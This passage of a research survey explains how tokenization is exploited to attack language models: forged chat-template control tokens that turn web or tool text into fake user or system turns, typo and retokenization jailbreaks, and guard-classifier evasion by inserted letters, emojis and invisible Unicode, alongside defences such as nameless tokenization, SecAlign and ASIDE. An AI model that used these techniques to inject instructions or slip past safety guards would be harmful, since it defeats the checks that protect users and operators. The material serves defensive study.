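Consistency training also worked on two smaller models. Matching probabilities reduced attack success from 32.0% to 0.5% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 38.5% to 9.5% in Gemma 3 4B. But it lowered accuracy on other tasks, and it didn't always help against other attacks. The next table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, along with the success rate of BEAST, an attack that adds an adversarial suffix.

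| Model and what the training matches | Knowledge | Maths | Instructions | Suffix attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, probabilities | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 | 65.5% → 81.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B, residual streams | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 | 65.5% → 45.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, probabilities | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 | 41.0% → 22.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, residual streams | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 | 41.0% → 17.0% |
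| Gemma 3 4B, probabilities | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 | 46.5% → 73.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, residual streams | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 | 46.5% → 24.5% |

Matching probabilities made OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 easier to attack with a suffix. Matching residual streams made all three models harder to attack, but the result for Gemma 3 is misleading. Under the suffix attack, 41% of its answers were broken text, such as one repeated token, which Wolf and colleagues counted as safe. Gemma 3 could also no longer do school mathematics. The OLMo 2 result is more convincing, because the model's resistance improved with smaller losses in its other abilities.

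A third variant, which also matches residual streams along the answer, reduced Gemma 3's accuracy much less (by 1.1, 7.7 and 13.7 points) but raised the success rate of the suffix attack to 76.0%. No variant combined small accuracy losses with reliable protection against other attacks in every model.

### Typing mistakes on purpose

People who can only send text can't choose token numbers directly, but they can change the tokens by misspelling words. A typo makes the tokenizer produce unfamiliar fragments, and Zheng and colleagues had found that models can hardly tell such fragments from retokenized words. Wolf and colleagues therefore replaced eight random characters in each of their 200 harmful requests and tokenized the result normally. OLMo 2 gave unsafe answers to 19.5% of the misspelled requests, compared with none of the originals.

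This attack requires no search, model weights or special access. Consistency training reduced its success to 0% when it matched probabilities and 1% when it matched residual streams, even though the training included no typos. The trained models didn't become more likely to refuse ordinary instructions containing typos, but their refusal rate on harmless requests that look harmful rose by about 6 percentage points. As before, the training had to include harmful prompts to work. After training on harmless prompts alone, the typos worked on 26.5% of requests, more than before the training.

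Carefully chosen typos are harder to defend against. Charmer, an attack that searches for up to 20 character changes, succeeded on 50.0% of requests to the original OLMo 2 and on 41.6% after training that matched probabilities. The same training lowered Charmer's success rate on Llama 3.2 3B from 48.0% to 17.0%. A text-only interface therefore blocks retokenization, but not attacks that produce a similar effect by changing the spelling.

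### Varying the cuts throughout training

Stochastic tokenization exposes a model to many segmentations of the same text during training. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) does this by randomly skipping merges, usually with a probability of 10%. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, "lowest" normally becomes "low" + "est·". If the program skips the merge of "lo" and "w", the word becomes "lo" + "w" + "est·". After training, the tokenizer applies every merge as usual.

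*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) gets the same kind of variety more simply. It tokenizes the text normally, then splits randomly chosen tokens into two shorter tokens from the vocabulary. It works with any tokenizer and can also improve a model that has already been trained. Small models trained this way became nearly perfect at questions such as which word contains the most of a given letter, while BPE-dropout helped much less. Sims and colleagues didn't test refusals.

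In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that StochasTok can't produce some segmentations because it splits tokens in two, one at a time. For example, it can't split "revolution" into "re" + "vol" + "ution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary, because the first split has to produce one of them. They proposed sampling evenly from all segmentations at a given distance instead. To test this, they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on word puzzles and attacked it with a version of Geh and colleagues' search. The attack cut accuracy from 94% to 6.1% after canonical fine-tuning, compared with 69.6% under attack after fine-tuning on evenly sampled segmentations.

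Those were multiple-choice questions, so the result doesn't show that the model would also keep refusing harmful requests. Wolf and colleagues tested refusals and found that fine-tuning OLMo 2 with StochasTok at a low rate reduced the success of adversarial tokenization from 40.0% to 20.5%. A much higher rate reduced it to 4.5%, but the resulting model also wrote 42% of its own tokens in non-canonical form.

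Developers with plenty of data may have less reason to pretrain this way. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) found BPE-dropout most useful when training text was scarce, and suggests that an earlier study saw little benefit because it used more data.

Stochastic tokenization doesn't guarantee that any of these weaknesses will be removed. An attacker can still search for an alternative segmentation that the model handles badly. Glitch tokens also remain in the vocabulary, although splitting words more often may give some rare fragments more training.

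### Models that read bytes

A model that reads raw bytes rules out retokenization. Its vocabulary contains one token for each possible byte and no merged tokens, so every text has exactly one segmentation. For example, "dog" can only be "d" + "o" + "g". Jain and colleagues note that such models avoid subword segmentation altogether.

This also removes the leftover fragments of BPE and the glitch tokens that come from them, though a model may still get little training on rare bytes. Developers still have to mark where one speaker stops and another begins, and keep those markers separate from ordinary text. Attacks that change the text itself also remain possible. A typo changes fewer tokens in a byte-level model, since one wrong letter no longer breaks up a whole word, but the model must still recognize the misspelled word. Putting spaces between letters hurt Altıntaş and colleagues' byte-level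 model about as much as their other models. A request in Base64 would also be as unusual for a byte-level model as for any other if its safety training contained only plain text.

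## Can ordinary text forge the markers that separate instructions from data?

The markers between speakers matter for security because models learn to treat text differently depending on its source. A user's request is an instruction, while a web page fetched by a tool is data, which the model should use but not obey. If the page's author can write a marker that opens a new user turn, the model may mistake the rest of the page for the user's words.

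*StruQ* (Chen, Piet et al., 2024) compares this problem to an old payphone trick. When a caller hung up, the phone signaled the exchange with a 2600 Hz tone on the same line that carried the voice. Callers could make free calls by playing that tone into the handset, for instance with a toy whistle from a cereal box. Databases had a similar weakness, and the most reliable remedy was to send commands and data separately. A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, so the separation has to come from tokens that only trusted software can insert.

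### One encoder for two kinds of text

Control tokens are supposed to separate instructions from data, but most software undermines this by using the same encoder for the trusted chat template and the untrusted messages. The encoder has to convert each marker written in the template into a control token, so it also converts the same characters when they appear in a message.

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, define what a safe system would need. Let C be the set of control tokens that the template uses, and E(t) the tokens that the encoder produces from a text t. Nobody can forge a marker if

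E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t that an attacker can choose

Text must never produce a control token, but ordinary tokenizers produce one even in the simplest case, when the text contains the token's written form. Anyone can look up these written forms for an open model, because its developers publish them with the tokenizer.

To find out how common the flaw is, Yang and colleagues started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. They excluded 120 without a chat template and 24 whose tokenizers wouldn't load safely. For each of the other 256, they rendered sample conversations to see which control tokens the template produces, then put those tokens' written forms into a user message. All 256 tokenizers turned some of this text into real control tokens.

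The usual advice is to turn on the `split_special_tokens` option, which makes the tokenizer treat the written forms of special tokens as ordinary text. But even with it on, markers could still be forged in 56.6% of the tokenizers. The option covers only tokens that developers registered as special, and many developers don't register the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning.

| Developer | Tokenizers tested | Still forgeable with the option on |
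|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta | 8 | 0% |
| Google | 5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0% |
| All, including others | 256 | 56.6% |

*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), a separate audit, had a similar result. It found only 67 distinct tokenizer configurations among the 400 most downloaded chat models. In 33 of those configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option doesn't cover the tool markers. This gap is dangerous because agents read web pages and emails from strangers through tool results.

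### Hosted services and crashing servers

Services that host open models can have the same flaw. In *MetaBreak*, Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether forged control tokens help jailbreak these services. They first asked a model on two chat platforms, Poe and HuggingChat, to repeat a word with a control token in the middle. The replies showed that neither platform filtered the token out.

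They then sent harmful requests to five chatbots on these platforms and to two commercial models through their APIs. On average, the requests succeeded 22.3% of the time on their own and 59.8% of the time with the attack. The control tokens seem to account for much of the attack's success. In tests on four open models, replacing each control token with a random ordinary token lowered the average success rate from 62% to 28.6%.

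The two commercial models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, have secret control tokens, so the attack arranged the messages in the conversation and let the service add real markers. Those results therefore don't show that ordinary text can become a control token in a closed model.

Forged tokens can also crash the software that runs a model. Some control tokens mark where an image or video belongs in a prompt. *Token Injection*, presented by Ding, Xu and colleagues at the security conference Black Hat Europe in 2025, showed that typing such a marker into a text-only request could crash an inference server, the program that runs a model for many users at once. The server counts the marker as an image, looks for the image data and fails because there is none. The fault is in the code around the model, so the model's training makes no difference. The team also searched for ways to read or manipulate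 other users' conversations, but found none.

They reported the problem to vendors in July and August 2025. Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA fixed it in their services, but four servers are listed as "No Response": SGLang, Ollama, Hugging Face's server and NVIDIA's own open-source server, TensorRT-LLM. MLX's developers did not consider it a vulnerability. Meta's entry is "Self-Dos", which presumably means that attackers could disrupt only their own session.

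The slides also list vLLM, a widely used open-source server, as fixed. But OSV's *CVE-2026-44222*, a public vulnerability record from May 2026, lists all versions from 0.6.1 until the fix in 0.20.0 as affected. This is evidently the same problem, since Corgea's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* credits Ding and Xu with discovering it. The earlier fix was probably incomplete or had not reached a release.

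### Taking away the markers' names

Ding and colleagues recommend removing control tokens from users' text. Filters that do this can damage legitimate messages, such as a bug report that quotes a chat template. Nameless tokenization, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, leaves every character of a message in place. A control token keeps its number and its embedding but loses its written form, so no text can produce it. The method has four steps:

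1. Make a copy of the tokenizer and empty the table that links the control tokens' written forms to their numbers. The copy splits ordinary text exactly as before.
2. Fill in the chat template with a placeholder where each message should go.
3. Find the markers in the result. Only the template can have written them, so the software can safely replace them with the control tokens' numbers.
4. Put the messages back in place of the placeholders, and encode all the text between the control tokens with the copy.

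The software encodes all the text between two control tokens together, because cutting it where the template's text meets a message could change how the tokenizer splits nearby words. On prompts without an attack, the method produced the same tokens as the normal tokenizer.

Nameless tokenization cannot turn text into a control token, because its copy of the tokenizer has no route from one to the other. Yang and colleagues tested this with 16,415 altered markers, using changes such as different capitals, invisible characters and unusual Unicode forms. The normal tokenizer produced control tokens from 27.3% of them, compared with 5.1% under the recommended option and none under nameless tokenization.

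They also asked five models to copy, identify, count or redact markers in a block of text. With normal tokenization, the models were right only 8.5% of the time, partly because copying a marker can mean writing a control token that ends the reply. Deleting the markers lowered accuracy to 2.2%, while the best of three filters raised it to 24.1% and nameless tokenization raised it to 59.9%. Nameless tokenization can't protect a service that accepts token numbers from users, because they can send a control token's number directly.

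### Does the number matter, or the look?

Nameless tokenization removes a forged marker's number but not its appearance. To measure the effect of each, Yang and colleagues gave the five models texts to classify or answer questions about. Each text ended with the same injected instruction to reply with a fixed code. Only the text just before the instruction varied.

| Before the injected instruction | Average attack success |
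|---|---|
| No marker | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% |
| Correct markers, encoded as ordinary text | 92.8% |
| Correct markers, encoded as control tokens | 99.9% |

The forged markers close the user's turn, add a short fake reply and open a new user turn. Imitating the markers' appearance raised the attack's overall success rate from 62.4% to 92.8%, a gain of 30.4 percentage points. Using their actual token IDs as well raised it to 99.9%, a further gain of only 7.1 points. Nearly all of that further gain came from Ministral 3 8B, where success rose from 67.2% to 100%. In the other four models, the token IDs added at most 2 points.

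However, these prompts gave the models little reason to distrust the text, since the system message only described the task. The researchers then added a warning that the user's message was data and that the model should ignore any instructions in it. The effect varied greatly between models:

| Model, with the warning | No marker | Control tokens | Same markers as ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
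| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0% | 99.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2% | 45.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

In Llama and Ministral, the warning stopped almost every plain injection, but forged turns still worked nearly every time. This is probably because the warning applies to the user's message, and a forged marker appears to end that message. Nameless tokenization, which encodes the markers as ordinary text, then prevented about half of the attacks on Llama and three quarters on Ministral. The warning had no effect on GPT-OSS, and nameless tokenization made no useful difference there. The defence helps most when a model already has some resistance that a forged marker would otherwise overcome.

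Attacks that forge tool results depend even more on the control tokens. Only two of the five models, Ministral and Qwen, have a template with a tool role, and the attack never worked on Ministral. On Qwen, nameless tokenization lowered the attack's success rate from 66.2% to 14.5% without the warning, and from 53.4% to 0.7% with it.

Forged system turns instead succeeded more often under nameless tokenization. Without the warning, their average success rate rose from 46.9% to 68.0%, and in Llama it rose from 25.7% to 90.9%. Yang and colleagues point out that the fake markers remain inside the user's turn, where they can make the model more likely to comply.

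The low starting point also helps to explain the increase. Llama followed the same instruction 63.5% of the time when the instruction had no marker, so a real system turn made this attack weaker. The forged text ends by opening an empty user turn, and some models may have reacted to the missing message instead of the instruction. Nameless tokenization removes this unintended weakness. An attacker who could choose would forge a user turn instead, because that attack had a higher average success rate with and without the defence.

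### What a control token adds in an agent

Zhan and colleagues found a much larger effect when the forged markers arrived in a tool result. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent reads a poisoned tool result, and counted how often the agent called the attacker's tool. The forged text closed the tool result, opened a system turn containing the attacker's instruction, and opened a new user turn.

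To isolate the effect of the control tokens, the researchers compared prompts with identical text whose markers were either control tokens or ordinary fragments. Fragments make the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, so the researchers split ordinary words in the control-token version until both versions had the same number of tokens. The table shows the results for attacks that call a harmful tool.

| Model | Role labels in plain words | Markers as ordinary text | Markers as control tokens |
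|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% |

With data-stealing attacks also counted, the control tokens added 39 to 66 points in every model except Qwen3-8B. An earlier study of Qwen3-8B found no effect, but it measured the probability of the attacker's tool call in cases where that probability was already above 99% and could hardly rise.

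Both groups tested Llama 3.1 8B, which helps reconcile their results. Turning its forged markers into ordinary text reduced attack success by 0.3 points in the plain task, 48.3 points when the system message had a warning, and 58 points when the attack was in a tool result. The control token seems to matter most when the model would otherwise treat the surrounding text as data.

Qwen3-8B can apparently infer from ordinary text that a new turn has begun. It normally reasons before it acts. When the researchers suppressed this reasoning, success with ordinary text fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while success with control tokens rose slightly. Control tokens can therefore take effect without reasoning, but text that imitates them often depends on the model making that inference.

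The effect starts with the control token's embedding. Zhan and colleagues kept the prompt the same and replaced only the input vector at each marker. In Llama, the average of the fragments' vectors gave a success rate of 58.4%. The vector of the nearest ordinary token gave 98.4%, compared with 98.2% for the control token. In Qwen3-8B, neither substitute matched the control token's success rate, but the vector of another control token did.

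This is causal evidence about the model's input, but it doesn't identify the attention heads that respond to the vector. The researchers suggest that models learn the signal during post-training, when control tokens appear only at real boundaries. In all three pairs they tested, the instruction-tuned model favoured control tokens more strongly than its base model.

An attacker doesn't need the control token if an ordinary token with a similar embedding works almost as well. Zhan and colleagues searched for alternative spellings of the markers to get past a defence that encodes all markers as ordinary text. The best spellings came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended attack, and in three of four models they used ordinary tokens with embeddings close to those of the control tokens. Zhu and colleagues had already used the same kind of substitution to evade filters. Nameless tokenization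 doesn't prevent this substitution, because the substitutes are legitimate text.

Some of these substitutes may be glitch tokens. In Llama 3.3, Zhu and colleagues measured an average embedding length of 0.006 for control tokens and 0.816 for ordinary ones. Under-trained tokens also tend to have very short embeddings, so a repair such as GlitchPatch might also block some substitutes, but this would need testing.

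### Sounding like the user

Misspelled markers work so well because models also infer who is speaking from other cues. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell studied this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). They put the same passages of web text inside the markers for five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) and trained a probe to identify the role from the model's activations. Because only the markers differed between roles, the probe could learn only their effect.

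They then applied the probe to a conversation with GPT-OSS-20B. With the correct markers, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation inside user markers. In four models, text written in a user's style scored between 76% and 88% as user text even inside tool markers.

The scores also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the success rate rose from 2% for the injected commands that scored lowest as user text to 70% for those that scored highest. Commands that included a statement that the text came from the user tended to get the highest scores.

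This is a correlation, but in another experiment the researchers changed the style directly. They added fake reasoning to harmful requests, written in the style of the target model's own. The fake reasoning got six OpenAI models to comply about 60% of the time, though they had almost always refused the plain requests. Rewriting the same arguments in a different style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones.

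Zhan and colleagues changed only the tokenization of the markers, keeping the wording and style fixed, and success changed by up to 66 points. This makes it too strong to conclude, as Ye and colleagues do, that the model's internal representation has no boundary between roles. The probe may capture a direction determined mostly by style, while other parts of the model still respond to control tokens.

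Models differ in how much they rely on content and on markers to judge where text came from. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) asked models whether snippets came from a tool. Some snippets had misleading content but no fake markers, and others had fake markers around random web text. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong about the snippets with misleading content but often wrong about those with fake markers. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content.

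An attacker can combine fake markers with user-like requests, and this works on closed models too. Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) had already shown in *ChatInject* that imitating chat templates raised average attack success from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo, a test environment for agents. Edelman and colleagues used the combined attack against newer models. In their own test, where the injected tasks were as harmless as the user's, it worked more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

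A test on AgentDojo compared malicious tasks in a tool result with the same tasks sent by the user. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the injected tasks and 28.6% of those from the user, so it treated the two almost alike. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 47.8% and 49.8%. The attacker had more freedom than in usual tests and could insert any characters into the tool result. Software that escapes unusual characters could block some of these attacks.

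A model could identify the speaker correctly by finding the most recent control token that opens a message and reading the role name after it. This is simple enough for a two-layer transformer. But in normal training data, the style of the text, the look of the markers and the control tokens all indicate the same speaker. A model can do well in training by relying on any of them, so it has little pressure to learn the reliable method.

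Edelman and colleagues found that a small two-layer model became vulnerable to fake markers after they trained it to resist misleading content. Before that training, the instruction-tuned model attended mainly to the content of nearby messages. Afterward, it resisted misleading content but attended to the latest role name that seemed to start a message, whether the marker before that name was real or fake.

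Training against one attack also did little to protect a large model, Qwen3.5-27B, against the other. After training to resist fake markers, it was just as vulnerable to misleading content. Training it on misleading content helped slightly against a few kinds of fake markers, but not against imitations of Qwen's own markers. The attention patterns in the small model suggest a mechanism, but nobody has identified the corresponding heads in a large one.

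### Training models to keep data separate

Developers can also train a model to ignore instructions in data. StruQ, a defence by Chen and colleagues, puts reserved delimiters between the instruction and the data and filters them out of the data. Some of its training examples have extra instructions in the data, and the correct answers ignore them. In tests on Llama and Mistral models, attacks written by hand succeeded less than 2% of the time. GCG, which searches for adversarial suffixes, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97% without StruQ.

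This training shows the model only the answer it should give. The loss, −log p(correct answer | prompt), raises the probability of that answer but doesn't directly penalize obeying the injection. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives the model two answers to each prompt, one that follows the real instruction and one that follows the injected instruction, and trains it to prefer the first. After this training, handwritten attacks never succeeded, and search-based attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time.

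Later tests were less favourable. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), GCG scored above 0.80 out of 1 against StruQ on two benchmarks and 0.72 against SecAlign on one of them. The study also describes an attack that bypasses the filter by using the ordinary tokens closest to the reserved delimiters. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) presents further attacks on this kind of fine-tuning that use knowledge of the model's architecture.

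Another approach is to mark every token of data, so that the separation doesn't depend on a few delimiters. One version adds a learned vector to each token's embedding to indicate its role. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of all data tokens by 90 degrees. In two dimensions, this turns the vector (3, 1) into (−1, 3). The dot product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, so a word's embedding as data is perpendicular to its embedding as an instruction. The software decides which text to rotate, and the contents of the text can't affect that decision.

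Yang and colleagues compared these two methods in versions of the same model, all with normal tokenization:

| | No separation | Added role vectors | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 86.1% | 85.1% | 74.7% |
| Plain injection succeeds | 7.4% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| Misspelled markers succeed | 74.0% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Forged user turn succeeds | 61.1% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Forged system turn succeeds | 98.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% |

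ASIDE stopped nearly every attack but lowered accuracy by 11.4 points. Adding nameless tokenization to it gave no further protection. Combined with the added role vectors, nameless tokenization lowered the success rate of forged user turns from 26.0% to 2.0% but raised that of forged system turns from 20.6% to 63.2%, so developers should test this combination before using it. These attacks used fixed texts, and an attacker who searched for text that defeats ASIDE might succeed more often.

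Edelman and colleagues propose a detector that requires no change to the model. The software can always identify each token's true source, so it compares that source with a probe's estimate of how the model internally represents it. If the probe classifies part of a tool result as user text, the software raises an alarm. The most effective probes were trained on conversations made of random tokens, which contain no attacks and no style to learn from. They separated clean from forged tool results almost perfectly and did better than probes trained on examples of injections.

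Asking the model who wrote the text is less reliable, because the injected text can include an instruction to lie. When it did, Gemma 4 31B attributed almost none of the forged passages to the user. The probes still caught these attacks, but they can detect only text that impersonates another speaker. They would miss an injection that persuades the model while remaining recognizable as tool output.

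## How do attackers use tokenization to slip past text classifiers?

A guard model that screens messages may interpret them differently from the model it protects. Chester (2025), in *Tokenization Confusion*, gives two conditions that text must meet to exploit this difference. The guard must label the text safe, and the target model must interpret it well enough to do what the attacker wants. A request garbled until it is unreadable meets only the first condition.

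Guards are often much smaller than the models they protect, because they check every message and developers want to keep the delay short. Prompt Guard 2, Meta's detector for prompt injections and jailbreaks, comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. A classifier this small learns from labelled examples which tokens tend to occur in attacks, and it may have little other evidence to use when those tokens disappear. A large model has read far more damaged text and can often work out the original words. Prompt Guard 2 rated one injection 99.7% likely to be malicious. After Chester put hyphens inside the injection's key words, the guard rated it 98.9% likely to be safe, although OpenAI's o3 could still read it.

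Chester doubts that anyone would put such a small guard in front of o3. The guard more likely protects a small model that a company runs itself, and that model may also handle hyphenated fragments poorly. The attacker therefore needs a change that disrupts how the guard's tokenizer splits the text but not how the target's does.

### One extra letter

Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found such a change by adding a letter to the front of certain words. Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025), in *The TokenBreak Attack*, describe how they put an "f" before "instructions", a word common in prompt injections. People and large models read the result as a typo, but some classifiers no longer recognized the attack. The team then automated the search for such changes and tried it on classifiers for prompt injection, toxic language and spam. The full paper, *TokenBreak* (2025), covers nine classifiers.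 Whether the attack worked depended on the model family:

| Model family | Tokenizer | What happens to the altered word | Vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | BPE | fin + struct + ions | yes |
| BERT, DistilBERT | WordPiece | fins + truct + ions | yes |
| DeBERTa-v2, DeBERTa-v3 | Unigram | "instruction" stays in one token | no |

When an "f" is added to the start of "instructions", both WordPiece and BPE combine it with part of the original word. WordPiece picks "fins" because it is the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the altered word, while BPE's merges join the "f" to "in".

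Unigram compares complete ways of splitting the text. Each vocabulary entry has a probability p, and the tokenizer picks the split with the highest total

score = log p(first piece) + log p(second piece) + …

The tokenizer can keep "instruction" whole even with a stray letter in front, because it doesn't fix how the string begins before processing the rest. The classifier then still receives the token it has learned to associate with attacks.

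In a practical test, the team manipulated three prompts that a guard with a BPE tokenizer had caught. The guard missed all three altered versions, and the targets that received them still understood them. With spam, the target is a person, who can easily read past a typo and may trust the filter that let the email through.

### Is it the tokenizer or the model?

HiddenLayer recommends guards with Unigram tokenizers. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison between model families can't confirm it. Every Unigram classifier in the table is a DeBERTa model, and every other classifier belongs to the BERT or RoBERTa family. These families also differ in architecture and training, so DeBERTa might resist the attack for reasons unrelated to its tokenizer. A controlled test would train the same classifier several times with different tokenizers, as Altıntaş and colleagues did for language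 models.

*TokenBreak* tests the tokenizer's effect more directly with a defence that puts a Unigram tokenizer in front of a vulnerable classifier and translates its pieces into the classifier's own tokens. This lowered the attack's mean success rate from 33.09% to 12.63% without changing the classifier, so the way the text is split must matter. But more than a third of the original success rate remained, and the experiment doesn't show how much of DeBERTa's resistance comes from its tokenizer.

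Unigram also protects against only some changes. Prompt Guard 2 is a DeBERTa model with a Unigram tokenizer, but attacks using hyphens still got past it. Chester then found a subtler weakness. The step before tokenization deletes all the spaces, so the tokenizer has to infer where words begin and end, and a well-chosen neighbouring word can make it split the text in the wrong place. For example, "put instructions" becomes "putinstructions", which the tokenizer splits into "putin", "struction" and "s".

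To find which words to split, Chester used a tool that shows how much each token contributes to the guard's verdict. The tokens "previous" and "instruction" contributed most. A program then tried every vocabulary entry in front of a chosen word and listed those that made the tokenizer split the word. Prompt Guard 2 rated one of the resulting prompts 82% likely to be safe and another 99%. A Qwen model, whose BPE tokenizer keeps the spaces, interpreted the first prompt correctly and began planning to comply.

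These are individual examples, and Chester says no recipe always works on the target. But they show that a Unigram tokenizer doesn't make a guard safe. Unlike adversarial tokenization, they need no special access to the target, because the attacker only sends text.

### Breaking up words with emojis

Other attacks split words with visible symbols. In *Emoji Attack*, Wei, Liu and Erichson (2024) studied judges, their term for guards that check a model's answers. They first put a space in the middle of the words in 402 short offensive phrases. Across four open judges, this lowered the share of phrases flagged by an average of 12%. They then inserted either spaces or emojis into 1,432 longer harmful texts. They placed each emoji at the split that changed the word's embedding the most, which they found with a small separate model. The table shows the share of texts each judge flagged as unsafe.

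| Judge | Original text | Words split by spaces | Words split by emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 81.3% | 64.6% | 35.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 79.1% | 72.4% | 51.3% |
| ShieldLM | 78.4% | 40.0% | 3.0% |
| WildGuard | 93.2% | 61.2% | 56.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.3% | 78.9% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| Gemini | 91.3% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Claude | 97.0% | 97.1% | 97.7% |

The four open judges, all built for this task, missed many of the altered texts. The four general-purpose commercial models flagged at least as many as before, and GPT-3.5 flagged far more. Wei and colleagues suggest that these models may have been trained on similar texts. They may also be better at reading broken words.

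Splitting the words explains much of the effect on the open judges. Their average detection rate fell from 83.0% to 59.6% with spaces and to 41.3% with emojis in random positions. Choosing the positions carefully lowered it only slightly more, to 36.5%. The rest of the effect presumably comes from the emojis, which add tokens with their own meanings. Commercial models sometimes reacted to those meanings. For example, GPT-3.5 flagged 27.3% of one set of answers without emojis and 57.4% with one particular emoji.

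An attacker normally can't edit a model's answer before the judge reads it, so Wei and colleagues included an example in the prompt that taught the model to put emojis inside its words. They combined this with four existing jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and gave 552 answers to ten judges. The average detection rate fell from 62.4% to 50.4%, though DeepSeek's rose from 69.4% to 70.7%. This comparison is less reliable than the one in the table because the model wrote a new answer each time. Some of the answers with emojis may have been less harmful, in which case part of the drop came from judges correctly flagging fewer answers.

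### A retest in 2026

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, tested emojis against guards that screen requests instead of answers. Their own guard, SelfGrader, asks a model to grade how malicious a request is from 0 to 100. It ignores the number the model would write and reads the probabilities of all 101 number tokens, then averages the numbers with those probabilities as weights. It repeats this with a question about how harmless the request is, and combines the two results:

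final score = ½ × (malicious score) + ½ × (100 − harmless score)

A request with a malicious score of 82 and a harmless score of 30 gets (82 + 70) / 2 = 76. SelfGrader blocks anything above 50.

The next table gives averages over six kinds of jailbreak against Llama 3 8B. SelfDefend, another guard, asks a model to pick out any harmful part of a request.

| Guard | Let through: normal → emojis | Attack succeeds: normal → emojis |
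|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 70.05% → 90.48% | 9.20% → 6.72% |
| SelfDefend | 43.69% → 43.06% | 6.29% → 3.76% |
| SelfGrader | 2.51% → 2.18% | 0.11% → 0.36% |

Llama Guard was clearly unstable, although it had already let most jailbreaks through without emojis. But fewer attacks succeeded overall when emojis were added. Of the requests that got past Llama Guard, roughly 13% succeeded without emojis and 7% with them. The emojis evidently also made the target model less likely to comply, so the attack did better on the first of Chester's conditions and worse on the second. Measuring only how often a guard misses an attack would have made the emojis look more dangerous than they were.

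SelfGrader's average stayed stable, but its results for some types of jailbreak changed. With emojis, it let through 9.1% of handwritten jailbreaks, up from 1.3%, but none of the multilingual ones, down from 11.75%. The retest also can't establish that reading probabilities protects SelfGrader, because other parts of its design may do so. It uses the target model as its own guard, so both have the same tokenizer and the same ability to read damaged words. Its prompt also includes graded examples, and without them it let through 70.27% of ordinary jailbreaks.

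SelfGrader also depends on tokenization, because each grade has to be a single token. The only numbers with single tokens in Vicuna 13B's vocabulary are 0 to 9, which limits SelfGrader to ten grades. It let through 18.5% of jailbreaks on Vicuna 13B but 5.95% on Llama 3 with ten grades, so the coarser scale can't be the only reason for the higher rate on Vicuna.

### Text that people can't see

Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to the characters of the world's scripts, includes characters that can stand in for ordinary letters but that most programs don't display. *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs* (Yeung, 2026) credits Riley Goodside with discovering in 2023 that language models can read messages written in these characters.

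Models can do this because byte-level tokenizers encode even these rare characters as short sequences of byte tokens. In DeepSeek's tokenizer, each invisible letter takes three or four tokens. The first two are always the same and the rest identify the letter, so a large model can decode the sequence like a simple substitution code. Variation selectors, invisible characters that normally change how an emoji looks, can carry hidden text in the same way.

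This meets both conditions unusually directly, because a guard that deletes or can't interpret these characters receives only a harmless message, while the target reads a second one. A programmer reviewing code may also miss an instruction that an AI reviewer will read. Yeung demonstrates the method on DeepSeek's chat service but doesn't measure how often it works or compare models. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) studied evasion attacks on jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors more generally and found them still vulnerable.

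### Strings that flip a verdict

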